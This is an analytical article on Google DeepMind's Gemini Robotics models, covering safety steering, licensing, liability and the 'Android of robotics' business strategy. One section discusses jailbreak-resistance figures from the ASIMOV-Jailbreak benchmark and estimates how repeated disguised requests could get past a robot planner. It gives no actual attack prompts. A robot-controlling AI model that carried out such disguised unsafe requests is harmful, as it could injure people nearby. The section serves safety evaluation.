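Here a is the planned movement, ∇C is the direction in which the cost rises fastest, and η sets the size of the correction. Suppose the robot should stay 10 cm away from a person's arm, but its planned path passes at 4 cm. If C is half the square of the shortfall and η = 0.5, the first correction moves the path out to 7 cm, the second to 8.5 cm and the third to 9.25 cm. A policy that refines its movements over several steps can correct them at each step, which helps keep the motion smooth and useful. Google DeepMind may steer version 2.5 in another way, or train it on examples of careful movement.

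Any method of steering a robot away from hazards must account for the robot's shape. Two arms can move their hands along the same path while their elbows pass through different parts of the room, so a path that is safe for one arm may cause the other to hit someone. Steering also works only for hazards the system has detected, and it can conflict with the task, since a robot picking up a cup beside someone's hand has to come close to the hand. Steering can make contact less frequent, but force limits are still needed to make contact harmless.

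### Resistance to disguised requests

The tests above mostly concern mistakes, but people may also try to make a robot do harm. Along with version 2.5, Google DeepMind released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open-source benchmark that tests whether a model resists unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks.

The company also reported that Gemini 4 Argon had 99.5% jailbreak resistance, compared with 82% for ER 2. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) points out that Google DeepMind did not identify the 99.5% as a score on the new benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, though both figures may come from it. Until the company names the test, other developers can't compare their own results with the 99.5%.

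The 99.5% is Argon's score, not version 2.5's; Argon only helped with that version's development. A robot that uses ER 2 as its planner has ER 2's level of resistance. On these figures, ER 2 failed to resist in 18% of cases, 36 times Argon's rate of 0.5%.

An attacker can also try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would get past ER 2 about 86% of the time (1 − 0.82¹⁰), and 100 attempts would get past Argon about 39% of the time (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and an operator could lock the robot after a few refusals. A limit on force or speed in the robot's own controller would still apply however the attacker worded the request, as long as the model couldn't change it.

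## The Android comparison as a business plan

Google DeepMind wants to supply the intelligence for robots that other companies build, much as Google supplies the operating system for other companies' phones. But it so far lacks most of the other things that helped Android spread. Google gave away Android's source code but keeps the Gemini Robotics models closed. It also has no robot equivalent of the app store, or of the search advertising that paid for Android. It could still build a good business among robot makers that can't afford to develop their own model, but it is unlikely to collect fees from the whole industry.

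### Where the comparison comes from

Hassabis made the comparison in an interview with WIRED in late 2025. According to The Decoder, he called the plan "a bit like an Android play" and described a version of Gemini that would work "almost out-of-the-box". Adapting a model to a new robot still takes a lot of work, since On-Device 2 failed most of the time on unfamiliar robots when it had only a little data from them.

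At about the same time, Google DeepMind hired Aaron Saunders, formerly chief technology officer of Boston Dynamics, as its vice president of hardware engineering. Semafor's *Google DeepMind hires Boston Dynamics CTO, deepens push into robotics* (2025) notes that in 2021 DeepMind's robotics chief had put the field ten years behind the rest of AI. Google also worked on hardware while supplying software to phone makers. From 2010 it worked with manufacturers on its own Nexus phones, partly to show other makers what Android could do.

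On 5 August, days after the ZeroHedge article, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced changes at Google DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Hassabis became chair and handed daily control of the laboratory to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*.

Kavukcuoglu gave his first interview in the new post to Jessica Lessin, editor-in-chief of the technology news site The Information. Lessin reported in her article, *In Robotics, Google Goes Android to Tesla’s Apple*, that he had offered some of his most detailed comments yet on how Google's plans for robots differ from those of other companies. Her title likens Tesla, which is developing both a humanoid robot, Optimus, and the AI that controls it, to Apple, which designs both the iPhone and its operating system.

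Lessin had covered an earlier attempt in December 2013, when she and Amir Efrati reported in The Information's *In-Depth* section that Andy Rubin, who had led Android, was working on robots for manufacturing and logistics. They described the project as a test of the methods that had worked for Android. Google had bought seven robotics companies in six months, according to Robohub's *Google makes big robotics investment* (2013), and its chief executive, Larry Page, compared the project to Rubin's last big bet, Android. Rubin left Google in 2014, and the company sold Boston Dynamics, its best-known robotics purchase, in 2017.

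That failure is weak evidence about the current plan. In 2013 no model could turn an ordinary instruction and a camera image into movements, so the companies Google had bought had little software worth sharing.

Ticong (2026), in *Google Brings Robotics Startup Intrinsic In-House to Boost AI*, reported that Google was taking over Intrinsic, an industrial robotics company founded by Google's parent, Alphabet, and also often called the "Android for robotics". Intrinsic makes software and tools for building robot applications. It remains a distinct group that works with Google DeepMind, according to Briefly's *Google takes control of 'Android of robotics' project*.

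### What made Android work

A photo app for Android doesn't need instructions for every make of camera. It asks Android for a picture, Android passes the request through a standard interface, and software from the phone's maker operates the camera. The developer writes the app once, and each maker supports the standard once. Without such a layer, someone would have to fit every app to every phone. For n phones and m apps, the number of jobs is

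n × m without a standard layer, and n + m with one

With 20 phones and 50 apps, that is 1,000 jobs compared with 70.

The saving depends on every phone working as the standard requires, so Google publishes a list of requirements and a free set of automated tests. A phone maker that wants to install Google's apps, including the Play app store, has to pass those tests and sign a licence.

Android's source code is free for anyone to change, and Amazon based the software for its Fire tablets on it. But a maker that builds its own separate version loses the Play store, which most phone buyers outside China expect to have, so Google could give the code away and still keep a good deal of control.

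Google earns money from searches and advertisements on phones and takes a commission on app store sales. More phones brought more searches, so Google could afford to charge phone makers nothing for Android itself.

### Which parts Gemini Robotics has

ER 2, the planner, comes closest to Android's standard layer. It can send an instruction such as "pick up the red toy" to any robot whose developer has written a function to receive it. But robots don't share a standard list of functions. A tidying program that calls a `navigate` function won't run on a robot whose developer gave that function another name, or on one that can't move across the room.

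The developer also has to build a good deal around the planner. Agentpedia's third-party *Gemini Robotics ER 2 developer guide* describes one program that tracks how fresh each camera image is and another that checks the planner's calls against an approved list and prevents a call sent twice from making the robot act twice. An adapter then converts the calls into the robot's own functions, and the robot needs physical interlocks beneath this software. A phone maker writes comparable software for its camera, but it follows a published standard.

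The VLAs save less work than Android does. For a robot that is new to the model, the evidence suggests that the owner must record demonstrations and fine-tune the model separately for each task. Twenty new robots and 50 tasks could still mean close to 1,000 rounds of recording and fine-tuning, though the model reduces the work in each one. Motion transfer could reduce the number of rounds, but Google DeepMind has shown it working only between robots in the training data.

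Compatibility would also be harder to test. Google DeepMind's published terms and model cards don't set a standard that a robot must meet to count as compatible. An automated phone test is cheap because correct software usually gives the same answer every time. A robot may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a tester needs many attempts. To be 95% confident that a robot succeeds at least 95% of the time, a tester who allows no failures needs

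n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 59

successful attempts in a row. For 100 tasks at a minute and a half per attempt, that comes to about 148 hours of testing for each type of robot. Someone would have to repeat at least part of it for every new checkpoint.

Google keeps control of the models too. The source code of its Safari SDK is public, and a trusted tester can download a fine-tuned On-Device checkpoint, but can't inspect or change its parameters. A robot maker that disagrees with Google therefore can't develop its own version of the model, as Amazon could with Android.

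Google has no app market for robots yet. A program that directs ER 2 could in principle be sold for use on many robots, if their makers agreed on a set of functions. A checkpoint fine-tuned to fold napkins on one robot is much harder to sell to the owner of a different robot.

Google also has no obvious way to make the models free, because a factory robot brings in no advertising revenue. A household robot might one day earn commissions by ordering groceries, but for now Google has to charge for the model or for the computing that runs it. Robot makers will compare that price with the alternatives, which phone makers had little reason to do with a free operating system.

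### What a customer agrees to

ER 2, the planner, is the easiest model to start using. It is in private preview on Google Cloud's platform for businesses. Google Cloud normally limits its preview AI products to evaluation and testing, but its *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* make an exception for ER 2, so businesses admitted to the preview may use it commercially. The VLAs are available only to partners and testers that Google selects, and everyone else can join a waitlist.

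Developers who use ER 2 through Google AI Studio or the Gemini API, which connects their programs to Google's models, must accept Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026). The terms took effect on 23 March, and ConductAtlas' automated record, *Gemini API Terms of Service*, showed the same version still in force in October.

Customers may not use the service to develop competing models, or try to extract the model's parameters. A robot maker that saved ER 2's decisions and trained its own planner on them could well break the first rule. That restriction matters because a small company might reasonably want to start with Google's planner and later replace it with its own.

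Google can also change its prices with 30 days' notice. An industrial robot may work for ten years or more, so its owner can't know what the planner will cost for most of the robot's life. A robot maker with enough bargaining power would presumably negotiate a longer contract.

#### Who keeps the recordings

A robot that sends ER 2 one image a second will send 28,800 in an eight-hour shift. If the developer uses the free service, Google can use those images to improve its products, and human reviewers may look at them. Google warns developers not to send sensitive or personal information through the free service, which rules it out for most homes and many factories.

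Google doesn't use images or instructions from paying customers to improve its products. It keeps them for a limited period to detect misuse and meet legal requirements. Developers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom get the same protection even when they don't pay.

These terms are fairly good for customers, but they weaken one of Google's possible advantages. A thousand robots using the paid API don't automatically provide data for a better model. Google needs partners that agree to share their recordings, as Apptronik does with data collected at its customers' sites.

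Testers upload recordings of robot movements to fine-tune a VLA, and the API's terms don't settle who may use those recordings. The terms allow data uploaded to the API's own tuning feature to be used only for tuning, but VLA testers use a different system and presumably sign a separate agreement. A robot maker has reason to read that agreement closely, because it might let Google add the recordings to its general training data. If it does, and motion transfer works well, a company could spend months recording its robot packing eggs, and a competitor's robot could then pack eggs too.

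#### Who answers for an accident

In its API terms, Google gives no warranty for its robotics models on any hardware and warns that the models may behave unpredictably. Customers agree to operate their robots entirely at their own risk.

Such a contract can divide the cost between Google and the robot's owner, but it doesn't bind a visitor the robot knocks over. The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, an injured person can claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished machine, and a contract can't remove that right. Google could therefore be liable in Europe if a court found that a defect in its model made the robot dangerous.

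Proving that could be difficult. If Apollo 2 drops a box on someone's foot, the cause might be the model, a poor demonstration used in fine-tuning, the balance controller or a worn finger joint. Several companies could blame each other. Apple-style integration has an advantage here because the customer deals with one company for both the body and the model.

### What the partners contribute

Apptronik is Google's closest partner. The investment research firm Sacra says in *Google Shadow Robotics Partnership* that Apptronik supplies its Apollo humanoid, the means to manufacture it and trials with industrial customers, while Google provides models and money. Sacra describes this as close to a "shadow robotics division" for Google. It also reports that Google made Apollo the exclusive humanoid for Gemini Robotics, but any such exclusivity can't have lasted, because Boston Dynamics has since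 become a partner too, with its own humanoid.

Google has partnered with Boston Dynamics to put Gemini into Atlas, a humanoid for manufacturing, according to Think Intelligence's *Google Is Building the Android of Robotics*. Boston Dynamics has years of experience with balance and movement, and Google DeepMind's part is to make Atlas useful for many tasks without an engineer programming each one. The July demonstration with Spot used only the planner, so it isn't evidence that Gemini can control Atlas's joints.

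According to robotics.press' *Alphabet's Robotics Platform Play Is Bigger Than Any Single Story*, Agile Robots, a German company, became a partner in March 2026. It owns the maker of the Franka arms. Parada thanks Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots in the July release, so the partners' machines include the robots that Google DeepMind used to demonstrate its main VLA. A robot maker without that relationship can't be sure its machine will work as well.

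Mercedes-Benz provided the production lines and the parts-collecting task for the trial of version 2.5. It is a customer, but it also has a stake in the result because it invested in Apptronik in 2025. A sale at full price to a factory with no such connection would be stronger evidence of demand.

Google DeepMind had more than 100 trusted testers by July, but a tester may be a laboratory with one robot arm, so the number doesn't show how many robots do paid work. Android also started small, with a single HTC phone in 2008. It needed a published standard and many manufacturers to become a platform.

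### The case for building both robot and model

Tesla and Figure, an American humanoid company, are each developing a robot and the model that controls it. This avoids much of the difficulty of sharing skills between different robots. Each company can choose sensors that suit its model, record every demonstration on the same design and move a camera if the robot's hand keeps blocking the view. When a finger slips, the company can change the rubber on the fingertip or the training data.

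Figure said in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts over 11 months at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Although this was only one job at one plant, the count gives a better idea of the amount of work done than the published results of the Mercedes-Benz trial do.

Tesla reported less progress at about that time. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that Optimus was still in research and development and that Tesla's factories weren't yet using it in any material way. Both statements predate the Mercedes-Benz trial, and either company may have made progress since.

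This approach is expensive because the company has to pay for both a large AI laboratory and a robot factory. Its data comes mainly from its own machines, and it has little to offer customers whose work suits a pair of arms on a table better than a humanoid.

### The case for open models

Other developers also want to supply many robot makers, but they let the makers download their models. The chipmaker Nvidia released GR00T N1, a model for humanoids, in March 2025. Physical Intelligence has released the parameters of π0 and π0.5. Meta also wants to become the "Android of robotics", according to The Rundown Robotics' *Google's robots learn to 'think' first*.

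A robot maker with a downloaded model can keep its recordings private and use the same checkpoint for as long as the robot lasts. It can also inspect and change the parameters, which lets it use reinforcement learning directly. Nobody can later charge the maker more for a file it already has the right to use. But the maker needs engineers and computers to fine-tune the model, and it may have no technical support.

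Nvidia's plan is closer to Android's business model than Google DeepMind's is. Nvidia sells chips, so it can give a model away and still profit if robot makers buy more chips. That gives it a strong incentive to make the model as cheap as possible, which would hurt a company trying to charge for one.

Nvidia named Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics among the companies with early access to GR00T N1. Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence*, from the same year, lists both as Gemini Robotics testers, so robot makers can evidently try several suppliers at once. A phone normally runs one operating system, but a robot can use one company's model for packing and another's for cleaning if its maker has connected both.

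Adoption of Physical Intelligence's open models is easiest to see in research. Cloak, HoloBrain-0.5 and CLIFT all used π0.5 as a starting point or a comparison. These are research projects rather than commercial deployments, but their engineers now know how to work with the model, and some of them will probably choose it again.

In China, Alibaba's Qwen team and Horizon Robotics have published details of how their models handle different robot bodies, so other developers can reuse the ideas even without the models. The evidence for both models comes from laboratory tests, and it is hard to predict from these how many manufacturers will adopt them.

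Google DeepMind's best answer is performance. In the CLIFT experiments, its On-Device model did far better than π0.5 after the same amount of practice. Google DeepMind staff took part in that study, and both models now have successors. Still, a robot maker would accept quite a few restrictions for a difference that large.

### Could one supplier collect a toll?

ZeroHedge's August article also predicted that the supplier of a universal model could collect a toll from the whole robotics industry. For that to happen, robot makers would have to find it cheaper to pay than to leave. A simple way to estimate the most that a supplier can charge per robot per year is

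toll = D + S / (N × T)

D is how much more the robot earns each year with this model than with the best alternative, after paying for the alternative. S is the one-off cost of switching, N is the number of robots of the same design, and T is the number of years over which the maker spreads this cost.

A robot maker that switches models has to pay for new demonstrations, fine-tuning and safety tests. Most of these are paid for once per design rather than per robot, so a maker with a large fleet can switch at a low cost per robot, and it can also afford to develop its own model. The figures below assume that a switch costs $200,000, spread over four years, and that developing a model costs $50 million a year. Both amounts are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on their exact values.

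| Robots of one design | Switching cost per robot per year | Cost of an own model per robot per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5,000 | $5 million |
| 1,000 | $50 | $50,000 |
| 100,000 | $0.50 | $500 |

If a rival model is equally good, D is zero and the toll can't exceed the switching cost. Makers with the fewest robots are then the least able to leave, so Google could charge a maker with ten robots up to $5,000 per robot, but a maker with 1,000 robots only up to $50 per robot.

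To charge large makers substantial fees, Google would therefore need a model that stays well ahead of every alternative, including the free ones. Pooling data from many makers could help. If recordings from 50 makers improve the model for all of them, no single maker can match it with its own data. But the makers would have to share recordings with a supplier that also serves their competitors, and motion transfer would have to work well between very different robot bodies.

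Safety approval could also make switching expensive. If insurers or regulators approved a robot only with a particular model, its maker would have to repeat the approval process to change suppliers. But the maker might also have to repeat it whenever Google replaced a checkpoint, which would be a reason to prefer a model that changes less often.

Easy adaptation makes it harder for Google to charge robot makers for using its model, even if it keeps its lead. If rival models can also adapt to a new robot within hours, a maker can switch to one of them just as quickly. The maker may even be able to reuse the recordings it made for Gemini, if its agreement with Google allows this.

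The planner already has this problem, because other general models can also write instructions and call a robot's functions. In tests by Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's Astra planned better than Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A developer who has written the functions for one planner can probably connect another without changing how the robot's motors are controlled.

To collect a fee from the whole robot industry, Google would need customers in China, which installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Google limits the Gemini API to a list of regions, and mainland China has not been among them. Chinese manufacturers can also use domestic models. Most phones in China run Android, but without Google's app store.

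Competition authorities would be another obstacle if Google got that far. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018, partly for requiring phone makers to install its search app and browser if they wanted the Play store. A court later reduced the fine slightly. A company that offered its robot model only with its own cloud service, for example, could face similar questions.

The general-purpose robot industry is also still small, so Google would have few customers to charge. The Next Web reported in July that rivals' robots were running into the same limits as Google DeepMind's and were still far from ready for homes. If Google charged $1,000 a year for each robot, it would need a million robots to earn $1 billion a year, and they would have to do enough useful work for their owners to keep paying.
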